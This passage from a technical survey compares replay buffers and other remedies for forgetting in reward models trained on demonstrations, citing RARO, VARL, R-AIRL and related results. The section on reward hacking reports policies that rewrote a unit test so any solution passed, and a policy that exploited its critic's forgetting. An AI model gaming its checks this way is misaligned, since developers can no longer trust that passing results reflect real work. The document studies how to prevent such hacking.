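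RARO stores every past policy answer with its question and expert answer. Half of the critic's comparisons use current answers and half use stored ones (α = 0.5). The critic judges each stored pair again and learns only from the new verdict. If the store is sampled uniformly, a strategy that the policy used throughout 10 of the first 300 steps would make up about 3% of the store at step 300 and appear in about 17 of every 1,000 comparisons.

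The experts' answers on DeepMath are final results without reasoning, so a correct old answer from the policy may be identical to the expert's. When the two match, the critic's best choice is to declare a tie, so storing the correct answer does not teach the critic that it is bad. A reward model that had to label every stored answer "not expert" would not have this protection.

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from RARO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

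| Version | Accuracy on DeepMath |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Removing the buffer caused the largest drop, but the next-largest was smaller by only about three of the 635 test problems. Without the buffer, RARO did no better than plain supervised training on the demonstrations, which reached 35.7%.

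The 5.9-point difference amounts to about 37 test problems. Cai and colleagues resampled the test set to estimate the uncertainty and got standard deviations of 1.9 points with the buffer and 1.8 without. If these errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is probably not due to the chance selection of test problems.

Resampling doesn't measure how much the result would change if training were repeated, but another experiment gives a rough estimate. Cai and colleagues tried five combinations of the tie rewards on the same task, and validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0%. If small changes to a run with replay move accuracy by less than two points, a drop of almost six points is unlikely to be chance. Runs without replay may vary more, though, because their training is less stable.

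The reported accuracy also comes from the checkpoint with the best validation score. The run without the buffer later broke down, so its final policy may have scored below 35.4%. A developer who watched validation accuracy could have stopped training before the breakdown and lost only the 5.9 points.

### From oscillation to permanent ties

Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic defaulted to ties, and progress effectively stopped. Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy had been exploiting the critic's forgetting by cycling through patterns that temporarily fooled it.

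The reward rules help explain why ties could end the run. If the policy changes strategy faster than the critic can adapt, the critic's accuracy may fall below 55%, and a tie then earns more on average than a guess. Once every verdict is a tie, all the policy's answers earn 0.6. GRPO compares answers within a group, so no answer gets an advantage and the policy has nothing to learn from. The same is true of the critic, whose verdicts all earn 0.55. Only a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model still pushes either role out of this state.

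Training can be healthy even when the critic often returns ties. In one such run, the critic rated about 70% of comparisons as ties after around 150 steps, and the policy could still learn from the rest.

The evidence for forgetting is weaker than the evidence that replay helped. Cai and colleagues inferred the cycling from the critic's reward over time. They do not report how often each pattern appeared. They also do not report how later critics judged old answers, which is the test for forgetting described earlier. The reward curve could look similar if the two roles were overcorrecting in response to each other, and replay might reduce that overcorrection if the stored answers contained errors in both directions.

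Sharing one model between the policy and the critic is another possible cause, because each policy update changes parameters that the critic uses. The critic could therefore lose an ability even if its own training data never changed. On DeepMath, the critic's loss has eight times the weight of the policy's, which should limit this effect. Separate models with replay scored 39.4%, so sharing did no obvious harm when the buffer was in place. Cai and colleagues did not train separate models without replay. That comparison would have shown whether a critic with its own parameters also needs the buffer.

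They measured the effect of replay on only one task, at one model size and with α = 0.5. With the buffer, RARO reached 49.1% on DeepMath at 3 billion parameters and 57.5% at 7 billion, but neither figure shows how much replay contributed. If larger models forget less, as the earlier objection about pretraining suggests, the benefit at 1.5 billion parameters may overstate what a larger model would gain.

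### Oscillation that replay did not stop

RARO's rewards were stable on DeepMath and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. But when Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poems, the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated even with the replay buffer. The validation score also oscillated but rose overall. The final policy was still much better than the alternatives. GPT-5 preferred its poems to the human ones 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the model from supervised training.

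This fits the earlier distinction between failures that the expert never produces and styles that the expert sometimes uses. The expert never gives a wrong answer to a maths problem, so a critic that remembers one can keep penalising it. Poets write both rhymed and free verse, and a policy that has drifted too far towards one may overshoot when training pushes it back. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect several equally valid styles, but they did not track styles over time, so this remains a guess.

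The poetry runs also gave the critic a reward of 0.5 for declaring a tie. A critic that can't tell two poems apart gets the same average reward by guessing, so it has less incentive to declare a tie. This could have made the policy's reward noisier. Every poetry run used the replay buffer, so we can't tell whether replay reduced the oscillation, had no effect or made it worse.

Damani and colleagues' method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), also uses replay. They trained a policy to write stories and compared a reward model that read the full story with one that read another language model's short description of the story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Since only the input differed, both versions should have had the same replay buffers.

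When the reward model was given full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories oscillated widely. This resembles the earlier length game, where old examples did not remove the cause. Storing more answers had not been enough here either, but giving the reward model descriptions instead of full stories made training more stable and led to a higher reward.

RARO and VARL both omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the oscillation in these runs did not come from that step turning tiny differences in score into large advantages.

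### A brief rise in reward hacking

VARL is for tasks where a program can check part of the result. If the policy's answer fails the check, its reward is zero. If the answer passes, the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a human or other demonstrator wrote it. In bug fixing, for example, a patch must pass the unit tests and look like a human's patch to earn a high reward.

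Damani and colleagues store only answers that pass the check, because the reward model's score for a failed answer never affects the reward. For each prompt, they pick one of the policy's eight answers at random as a possible negative. Half of the negatives in a batch come from a first-in-first-out buffer of recent answers, and half come from a reservoir. The share of negatives from the latest step, α, depends on the size of the first buffer. If that buffer held only the latest step's answers, α would be about 0.5 late in training. If it held equal numbers from the last ten steps, α would be about 0.05.

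One experiment tested whether VARL would prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward without doing the intended task. Each prompt contained a number puzzle, a file for the solution and a file with the test that checks it. The policy was supposed to return the test unchanged, but it could also earn the reward by rewriting the test so that any solution passed. Training with the test alone quickly led to this hacking.

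With VARL, the hacking rate rose around step 30 and then quickly fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacking became common, the reward model classified it as typical of the policy and gave it a lower reward. The trained policy hacked in about 1% of answers and solved about 60% of the puzzles. When policies were trained first on the demonstrations and then on the test reward, they hacked in more than 96% of answers, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

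The fall in hacking after step 30 could have happened without replay. The current answers still contained many hacks at that point, so a reward model trained only on the latest outputs could have learned to penalise them. Replay would matter later, by keeping hacking from coming back. Hacking did not come back in VARL, but the run lasted only about 117 steps (one pass through 15,000 training examples, with 128 prompts per step). The bug-fixing and story runs lasted about 170 and 195 steps. RARO's run without a buffer began to oscillate only after about 300 steps, so VARL's runs may have been too short for slow forgetting to appear, although steps in the two methods are not directly comparable.

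The stored hacks may still have contributed to the low final rate. About 10% of the demonstrations in this experiment contained hacks, so a policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would hack 10% of the time. If hacks make up 1% of the policy's passing answers, the ideal reward model under latest-only training gives a hack a score of $0.10/(0.10+0.01)\approx0.91$ and an honest solution $0.90/(0.90+0.99)\approx0.48$, which encourages more hacking. If old hacks raise the share of hacks among the negatives to 20%, the scores become 0.33 and 0.53, and the honest solution scores higher. The bias against earlier habits would be useful here. Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the real reward model may have been far from the ideal one.

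VARL also updates its reward model only when the model's accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%, so that it does not get too far ahead of the policy. This prevents forgetting while updates are paused, but it may also stop replay from repairing earlier forgetting. In the earlier invented run with forgetting, the reward model's accuracy on current outputs never fell below 93%, even though it had forgotten most round-1 failures. The rule would have blocked all further updates, including updates on the stored examples that could have repaired the damage. Updating when accuracy on either current or stored answers falls below the threshold would avoid this problem.

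The ablations in *Right in the Right Way* vary the reward formula, the reward model's input and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but not the buffers. So although VARL trained successfully with replay, its results don't show whether replay was necessary. Damani and colleagues say their engineering choices reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

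### Correct answers as negatives or as positives

VARL labels correct policy answers as negatives because its reward model is supposed to learn what makes a solution look human. A reward model meant to recognise good reasoning needs those answers labelled as positives. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces R-AIRL to train such a reward model, counting a policy answer as positive if its final result matches the expert's.

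The positives and negatives both include the policy's writing, so the reward model can't separate them by style alone. The negatives also include expert solutions with errors added, so the expert's style does not guarantee a high score either. The labels for policy answers are still imperfect, because faulty reasoning can reach the right result. But they do not depend on which checkpoint wrote the answers, so they would stay equally valid if a developer stored the answers and replayed them later.

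R-AIRL's results show that stability can depend heavily on how often the reward model scores a solution, as well as on the choice of negatives. The reward model can score the whole solution once, every 15 tokens or at every token. For one 7-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, these choices gave the following accuracies.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert solutions | 70.1% |
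| R-AIRL, one score per solution | 85.8% |
| R-AIRL, a score every 15 tokens | 78.8% |
| R-AIRL, a score for every token | 38.4% |

The paper attributes the instability of per-token scores to individual mistakes by the reward model, which make the policy's reward noisier. The effect varied between models, and another policy, with 4 billion parameters, reached 90.4% with one score per solution and 89.6% with one score per token. Across three policies and three datasets, the best R-AIRL version beat supervised training in seven of nine cases, and one score per solution usually worked best.

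The learned reward sometimes rose while the policy's accuracy did not, which the paper calls reward–task decoupling. On one benchmark, it compares the learned reward and the reward model's accuracy with the policy's accuracy on held-out questions. If the reward model's accuracy falls to 50%, the policy may have become as good as the expert, but only if the policy's answers have also improved. The same comparison would help to interpret RARO's ties.

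The saved reward models could also pick out better answers from a policy they had not trained against. Each scored 16 answers per question from a supervised model, and choosing the highest-scoring answer beat choosing at random by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points in all 18 combinations tested. This result makes severe forgetting of ordinary reasoning errors less likely, but the models could still have forgotten other failures, because the test did not compare early and late reward models.

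### Stable training without stored answers

Without replay, Ye and colleagues' Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) kept answer length stable, while RARO broke down after a few hundred steps. The two methods differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

GAD's reward model has its own parameters and learns directly from labelled pairs. RARO's critic shares its parameters with the policy and is trained by reinforcement learning on its own verdicts, which is a noisier way to learn the same labels. GAD also trains its policy on the demonstrations before adversarial training begins, while RARO starts from a general instruction-tuned model. A policy that starts closer to the expert may have fewer crude failures to cycle through.

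The tasks also differ. GAD imitates a chatbot's full responses, which contain many clues that a pretrained model can recognise and keep using. On DeepMath, RARO's critic compares short final answers and often has to solve the problem to tell which is the expert's. That ability may be easier to lose, but no experiment has swapped the tasks or the reward models to test this.

GAD's stability shows that training a reward model on only the latest outputs can work for a long time. It doesn't show that the reward model could still detect old failures, since length is only one possible failure and the policy may never have produced outputs that tested for the others. Scoring GAD's early answers with its late reward models would check this without another training run.

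### Pooling answers between rounds

Some methods train in a few long rounds instead of updating the reward at every step. Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no separate reward model. In each round, the latest checkpoint answers 50,000 prompts, and the policy is then trained to score the human response above the checkpoint's answer. A response's score is the change in its log-probability since that checkpoint.

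From the second round on, SPIN combines the new answers with those from the previous round, for a total of 100,000 pairs, so half of the negatives are current. This is a first-in-first-out buffer that keeps only one past round, so a failure that appears only in the first round leaves the training data after the second.

Cai and colleagues also tested a similar method without the older answers, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In each of three rounds, they sampled one answer per question and paired it with the expert's answer, which they treated as the preferred response. They had GPT-5 rate the resulting poems from 1 to 7 and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100.

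| Policy size | Supervised starting point | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 53.7 | 48.6 | 10.3 | 29.3 |
| 3 billion | 57.4 | 58.7 | 57.1 | 69.8 |
| 7 billion | 65.4 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 54.1 |

The smallest policy collapsed in the second round and partly recovered in the third, while the other two peaked in different rounds. Training on each new set of answers did not guarantee steady improvement. But three rounds are too few to establish cycling, and the scores do not show which failures appeared in each round. Cai and colleagues did not try adding the previous round's answers, so we cannot tell from these results whether SPIN's mixing would have helped.

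Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi did make this kind of comparison in the iterated RLHF experiment described earlier, where pooling preferences from all rounds gave the best policies. By the fourth round, the latest round's share of the pooled data had fallen to 25%.

Wolf and colleagues used preference labels, which are better suited to pooling than demonstrations are. A preference label records which of two policy answers is better, so it remains correct when the policy improves, and a good answer from the first round can still be labelled "preferred" in the fourth. In learning from demonstrations, the same answer would usually be treated as a negative because a policy wrote it, which can bias the reward as described earlier. The benefit they found is therefore a poor guide to how much history a reward model should use when its labels show only who wrote each answer.

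### Published mixtures

The table lists the main mixtures. For methods that train in rounds, the current share is the fraction from the latest round.

| Method | Stored data | Current share | Compared with no history? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColdGANs, Scialom and colleagues | Outputs from the last few training steps | About 98% of negatives, if classes are balanced | Yes | Almost no difference in text quality |
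| RARO, Cai and colleagues | All past policy answers | 50% | Yes, on DeepMath at 1.5 billion parameters | 41.3% accuracy with replay, 35.4% without |
| VARL, Damani and colleagues | Recent answers and a reservoir, both limited to answers that pass a check | At most about 50% late in training | No | Hacking rose near step 30, then fell to about 1% |
| GAD, Ye and colleagues | None | 100% | Not applicable | No length drift over thousands of steps |
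| Iterative DPO, Cai and colleagues | None | 100% | Not applicable | Poetry scores rose and fell between rounds |
| SPIN, Zixiang Chen and colleagues | Answers from the previous round | 50% from the second round | No | Benefit of the older answers unknown |
| Iterated RLHF, Wolf and colleagues | Preferences from all rounds | 100%, falling to 25% by round 4 | Yes | Pooling all rounds gave the best policies |

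## When replay does harm, and remedies that store no past outputs

A replay buffer can damage a reward model by supplying good answers labelled as failures, repeating the same answers until the model memorises them, filling batches with negatives that are too easy, or making an answer's source a better predictor of its label than its quality. Each problem shows up differently in the logs. Some remedies for forgetting need no stored outputs, but researchers have tested them mostly on image models, or on language models that write text rather than score it.

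### Good answers labelled as failures

Early in a run, nearly every policy answer is worse than the demonstration, so the label "not expert" is a reasonable sign of low quality. Later, many answers are as good as the demonstration, but they enter the buffer with the same label. If a prompt has one demonstration and 20 correct policy answers in the buffer, the reward model can tell the demonstration from the others only by something unrelated to correctness, such as wording or layout. With unlimited demonstrations, it would score answers that match the expert's at about 0.5, but with only one per prompt, it can learn to score them much lower.

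To detect this, the developer can have an independent grader pick out good policy answers to held-out prompts, then track the reward model's scores for those answers. If the scores fall while the grader accepts a growing share of the buffer, the buffer's labels are probably the cause.

The simplest fix is to check the stored answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests R-AIRL's rule, which labels matching answers as positive, on a 3-billion-parameter policy. With the rule, the policy solved 56% of the GSM8K maths problems, up from 31% without it. The chance that the reward model scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one rose from 62% to 77%.

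This is the best evidence from language models that labelling answers by who wrote them can do serious harm. But the rule applied to both new and stored answers, and R-AIRL's buffer keeps only the 50 latest batches, so the test does not show how much of the harm came from replay.

### Treating policy outputs as unlabelled

Many tasks have no final result to check. For these, Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the policy's outputs as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes, and assume that these successes are distributed like the demonstrations. The average loss from labelling every policy output "not expert" then splits into two parts:

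$$\mathbb{E}_{m}[-\log(1-D)]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[-\log(1-D)]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[-\log(1-D)]$$

Here $m$ is the distribution of policy outputs, old and new. The developer can measure the left-hand side and the first term on the right. Subtracting one from the other gives the loss on the failures, without anyone having to know which outputs failed. The corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{PU}}=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[-\log D]+\max\Big(-\beta,\;\mathbb{E}_{m}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[-\log(1-D)]\Big)$$

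where $\beta\ge 0$ is a small allowance for noise in each batch.

The table compares two invented reward models when half of the policy's answers are good ($\eta=0.5$).

| Reward model | Score of demonstrations | Score of good policy answers | Score of failures | Ordinary cross-entropy | Estimated loss on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges quality | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.05 |
| Judges authorship | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | −1.05 |

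Ordinary cross-entropy gives a much lower loss to the reward model that classifies answers by who wrote them. But that model's estimated loss on failures is −1.05, and a true loss can't be negative. The negative estimate shows that the model rejects good policy answers while accepting equally good demonstrations. When the estimate falls below $-\beta$, Xu and Denil's algorithm reverses the gradient step for that term, which raises the scores of policy outputs.

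They tested the correction on three simulated robot tasks, with reward models that scored camera images. On an easy walking task, every method performed nearly as well as the expert. When a robot arm had to lift an object, the corrected method again came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL. On the hardest task, stacking two blocks, it did much better than GAIL but fell short of the best possible performance. Each result is an average of five runs.

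The method needs a good value of $\eta$. On the lifting task, a low value made the reward model classify everything as failure, a high value made it classify everything as success, and 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil kept $\eta$ fixed, although they note that the true share of successes rises as the policy improves. For text, a developer could estimate $\eta$ by grading a sample of the buffer. If 120 of 200 answers are acceptable, $\eta$ is about 0.6, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

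The correction does not remove the bias against the policy's earlier habits. In the earlier example, experts write 50% lists and the negatives contain 65%. The optimum of the corrected loss is $D=\eta\,p_E/m$ as long as this is at most 1. With $\eta=0.5$, lists score 0.38 and paragraphs 0.71, compared with 0.43 and 0.59 under ordinary cross-entropy. The corrected loss gives paragraphs a larger advantage because it is based on the assumption that successes are distributed like the demonstrations, so the surplus lists count as failures. A developer with this problem should raise the current share α instead.

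### Memorising the buffer

A reward model that draws 256 negatives per step from a fixed store of 10,000 trains on each of them about 26 times in 1,000 steps. It can then lower its loss by memorising particular answers, which does not help it recognise the same failure in a new one. Memorisation shows up as higher accuracy on the stored answers than on the same checkpoints' answers to held-out prompts. If these accuracies are 99% and 75%, say, replay is preserving the reward model's accuracy on the stored answers much better than its ability to spot the failure in new ones.

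How often an answer is repeated depends on the type of buffer. If the policy adds 1,000 answers per step, a first-in-first-out buffer of 10,000 holds each answer for 10 steps and draws it 0.26 times on average. Enlarging this buffer does not increase repetition, because each answer stays longer but is proportionally less likely to be drawn at any step. In a reservoir of the same size, an answer that survives for 1,000 steps is drawn about 26 times. A reservoir of 100,000 cuts this to 2.6, and its answers take up less than a gigabyte.

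A reward model can also memorise its demonstrations, and a larger buffer does not help with that. On the lifting task, which had 50 expert trajectories, Xu and Denil tracked the scores of demonstrations inside and outside the training set. GAIL's discriminator kept scoring the training demonstrations highly, but its scores for the held-out ones fell as training went on. With the corrected loss, the scores for both sets stayed near 100%. A language model developer can run the same check by holding back a few hundred demonstrations. If the held-out scores fall while the training scores stay high, the reward model needs more demonstrations or fewer updates.

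Altering the inputs also makes memorisation harder. GAIL failed to learn the lifting task at all until Xu and Denil randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the images and added other regularisation. Paraphrasing might do the same for text, but a paraphrase can remove the flaw that the reward model should penalise.

### Negatives that are too easy

Liang and colleagues object to SimGAN's buffer because it halves the number of current samples in each batch. This does the most harm when the old samples are easy. For a negative, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score equals $D$, so an answer with $D = 0.001$ has a hundredth of the effect of one with $D = 0.1$. If 240 of 256 stored negatives have $D = 0.001$, most of the batch's computation goes to examples that barely change the model.

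Easy negatives can still push the scores to extremes over many steps, because the loss keeps falling as $D$ approaches 0. This can leave the policy without a useful reward. Suppose the reward is $D$ itself and two answers score 0.001 and 0.002. The better answer earns only 0.001 more, so the policy learns almost nothing from the difference unless GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also magnifies noise, as noted earlier. Using the raw scores as the reward keeps more of the signal, because they are −6.9 and −6.2, a difference of 0.7.

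When the reward model is overconfident, accuracy in the logs is close to 100% on both current and stored answers, and rewards within a group are almost identical. The remedy is to draw fewer of the negatives that already score very low, while keeping a small random sample of them in case the reward model starts to forget them. Pausing updates when accuracy is high, as VARL does, also limits overconfidence.

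VARL's filter serves a similar purpose by keeping failed answers out of the reward model's training. Damani and colleagues report that it makes the reward more useful and stable. But without a separate check to penalise failed answers, such a filter would remove the failures that replay should help the reward model remember.

### Learning who wrote the text

A language model may have habits that hardly change during training, such as opening answers with "Certainly!" Such a habit appears in nearly all of the outputs in the replay buffer, while each kind of failure appears in only some of them. Replay can therefore make a harmless habit a more reliable sign than any failure that an answer came from the buffer. The policy may then learn to drop "Certainly!" without improving its answers.

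R-AIRL guards against this by relabelling good policy answers and adding errors to expert solutions. In the same 3-billion-parameter experiment, the correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with relabelling, and to 0.54 with all the added errors. The added errors also reduced the reward's correlation with format to 0.11.

The effect on the policy was smaller. Three kinds of added error left its accuracy between 56% and 58%, about the same as with relabelling alone. The errors helped more when the reward model chose the best of several answers. This selection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points with relabelling alone, and by 18 when the errors included altered arithmetic symbols.

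These results suggest testing a reward model on held-out demonstrations and two changed copies of each, one with an error added and the other rewritten in the policy's style. If the reward model measures quality, the error should lower the score much more than the change in style does.

Another remedy is to restrict the reward model's inputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes PARED, in which the reward model's only inputs are a fixed set of response features chosen by the developer. The reward model can't penalise a response for opening with "Certainly!" if no feature reveals the opening word, but it also can't penalise failures that the features don't capture.

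Xu and Denil created the authorship problem artificially by giving the objects around the robot different shapes in the demonstrations and in the policy's environment. The discriminator could then tell demonstrations from policy behavior by the shapes alone, without using any information about the task. The corrected loss still did better than GAIL, which suggests that it also helps against such clues.

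### Protecting the weights that mattered

Liang and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting without storing any old fakes. They adapted elastic weight consolidation, a method that lets a network's less important weights change freely and resists changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on. For a reward model with weights $\phi_i$, the loss becomes

$$L(\phi)=L_t(\phi)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\phi_i-\bar\phi_i)^2$$

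Here $L_t$ is the loss on the latest outputs, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, $S_i$ measures how important weight $i$ has been, and $\bar\phi_i$ is an average of its past values. If $\lambda=10$ and two weights each move by 0.5, the penalty is 5 for a weight with importance 4 and 0.05 for one with importance 0.04.

At regular intervals, the method measures the current importance $Q_i$ as the square of the loss's gradient with respect to weight $i$. It then updates two running sums:

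$$S_i\leftarrow\gamma S_i+Q_i,\qquad P_i\leftarrow\gamma P_i+Q_i\phi_i,\qquad \bar\phi_i=P_i/S_i$$

The discount $\gamma$ keeps the penalty from tying the discriminator to its poor early versions. It also limits how long past measurements affect the penalty. Liang and colleagues updated the sums every 10 iterations with $\gamma=0.99$ in one of their best settings. A measurement then keeps 37% of its weight after 1,000 iterations and less than 1% after 5,000.

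They compared this penalty with simpler ones on the eight clusters arranged in a circle, running each version ten times. The real data have an Inception Score of about 7.87.

| Penalty on the discriminator | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.84 ± 2.33 |
| Pull every weight towards zero | 5.97 ± 1.67 |
| Pull every weight towards its past average | 7.31 ± 0.16 |
| Pull weights towards past values according to importance | 7.67 ± 0.11 |

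Pulling the weights towards zero preserves no information about old fakes, yet it produced about two thirds of the full improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from more stable training rather than less forgetting. Liang and colleagues note that the penalty can be seen as slowing the discriminator's learning, by a different amount for each weight. When they tested forgetting directly on successive sets of fake digits, accuracy on old sets still fell with the penalty, though less than without it.

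The penalty also improved larger image models. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID of three GANs from 41.4 to 34.8, from 30.2 to 29.7 and from 27.2 to 25.5. On CelebA, it lowered the FID of one GAN from 12.5 to 10.9. When Liang and colleagues applied it to a GAN that writes image captions, BLEU-4, the overlap with human captions, rose from 0.567 to 0.594. But the captions also became less varied, with the overlap among them rising from 0.317 to 0.388.

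For a language model's reward model, the penalty would take more space than replay. Its two sums need two extra numbers per weight, which at 2 bytes each is 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 4.7 gigabytes for the whole text history in the earlier example. A developer would choose the penalty mainly when they cannot keep the old outputs, for instance because the outputs contain private data. The penalty also avoids labelling old good answers as failures, but if the reward model has already learned from such labels to score good answers too low, the penalty may preserve that mistake.

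### Retraining from scratch

Training a new reward model on all the outputs so far, in random order, removes the effect of the order in which the policy produced them. This replaces continual training but still requires a buffer of stored outputs. The fresh model used earlier as a diagnostic can replace the current reward model if it does better on old failures.

Repeated retraining can take a lot of compute. In a run that stores 1,000 answers per step, training on the full history every 100 steps means processing 1.5 million negatives by step 500. Training on a random sample of 20,000 each time cuts this to 100,000, fewer than the 128,000 that a continually trained reward model would process at 256 per step. Fresh networks worked better than continual fine-tuning in the poker experiments described earlier, but no comparable test exists for reward models trained on demonstrations. Retraining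 also changes the reward abruptly, and it does not fix wrong labels or rotation.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

A developer can also average the weights of several saved reward models, which gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. If the score is a linear function of the weights, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. In a neural network the two can differ greatly, especially when the saved models have moved far apart. As with averaged scores, the result may fail to penalise a flaw that only one of ten saved models penalises.

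Averaging can also make rotation worse if the policy trains on the averaged model. In the earlier length game with alternating steps, suppose the policy responds to a running average that gives half its weight to the latest penalty. The average lags, so it keeps penalising length after the answers have become too short. On the first swing, they become 157 tokens too short, compared with 102 without averaging. An average over one or more complete cycles is close to zero, which is the correct penalty in that game. Averaging is therefore safer for producing a final reward model for later use than for steadying the reward during training.

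### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty raises the reward model's loss when small changes in its input cause large changes in its score. In the length game, this shrinks the preference $y$ a little at each step. With a step size of 0.5, the reward model's update becomes $y\leftarrow y+0.5\,(x-0.5y)$. The first swing now leaves the answers 42 tokens too short instead of 102, and later swings die away.

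The penalty counters overcorrection, which replay can make worse. It may also slow forgetting, as Thanh-Tung and Tran's test on old fake digits suggested. But it adds no information about failures missing from the batch, and too strong a penalty would stop the reward model from distinguishing answers that differ in small but important ways.

The penalty is also harder to apply to text, because a token cannot change by a small amount. The developer would have to apply it to the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Changing one digit in a maths solution moves these vectors very little but should change the score a lot. Pulling the reward model's weights towards their starting values is easier to implement and gives similar damping in the length game.

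### Generating old outputs again

Saved policy checkpoints can write new negatives, as described earlier, but the new answers still need sound labels.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied a version of this idea called self-generated replay. Before training a language model on a new task, they freeze a copy and sample text from it. During training, they penalise changes in the model's predictions on that text. In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on numbers in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on earlier tasks, while self-generated replay preserved it completely.

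Marek and colleagues found the same results with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and tracked its accuracy on three tests of general knowledge and science. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from another model's training data. Training on the other model's data with the usual next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay. They suggest that this loss forced the model to learn a new distribution, while the penalty only trained it to keep its old predictions.

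A reward model usually can't generate its own replay data, so a policy has to generate it. The latest policy is unsuitable because it has been trained to avoid the old failures. If the old failure was padding, for example, the developer needs a policy checkpoint that still pads its answers and a copy of the reward model that penalised padding. The current reward model could then be trained with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the two reward models' scores. If the old one scores a padded answer 0.1 and the current one scores it 0.5, the divergence is 0.37, and it falls to zero when they agree. This penalty would also preserve the old reward model's mistakes, so it should apply only to confirmed failures.

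Replay also works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two models on English and then on Spanish. One, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, could learn Spanish without losing English. The other, which had 6 million parameters and was trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, even with replay. A reward model built on a small, heavily trained language model might face the same limit, though telling demonstrations from failures probably requires much less capacity than learning a language.

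Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but they required proportionally more steps to learn the new material. Replay allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting. Because the policy keeps changing, a reward model that learns slowly may still detect old failures but miss new ones. Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, and none used a reward model, so the applications to reward models here are inferences.

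### Which remedy to try first

The table lists a remedy to try first for each symptom. "Language models" in the last column means that an experiment on a reward model for language supports the remedy, though usually on a single task.

| Symptom | First remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model stops penalising old failures, but a fresh one trained on all the data does penalise them | Replay old outputs | Language models: RARO's accuracy fell without replay |
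| The same, but the developer cannot keep old outputs | Penalise changes to important weights | Inference from the GANs of Liang and colleagues |
| Scores of good policy answers fall, and a check on answers exists | Relabel or remove answers that pass | Language models: R-AIRL tested relabelling |
| Scores of good policy answers fall, and no check exists | Use the positive-unlabelled loss | Inference from the simulated robots of Xu and Denil |
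| The policy overshoots the expert away from its own earlier style | Raise the current share α | Inference from arithmetic |
| Accuracy is much higher on stored answers than on held-out old ones | Enlarge the buffer or generate new answers from old checkpoints | Inference |
| Accuracy is near 100% and rewards within a group barely differ | Draw fewer easy negatives and use raw scores as the reward | Inference |
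| A change of style lowers the score more than an added error does | Add corrupted demonstrations to the negatives | Language models: R-AIRL's reward tracked correctness better |
| The policy swings between opposite errors | Add a gradient penalty or pull the weights towards their starting values | Inference from small GANs |
| Even a fresh reward model trained on all the data misses the failure | Change what the reward model reads, then try a larger one | Language models for the input, from VARL's stories; inference for size |
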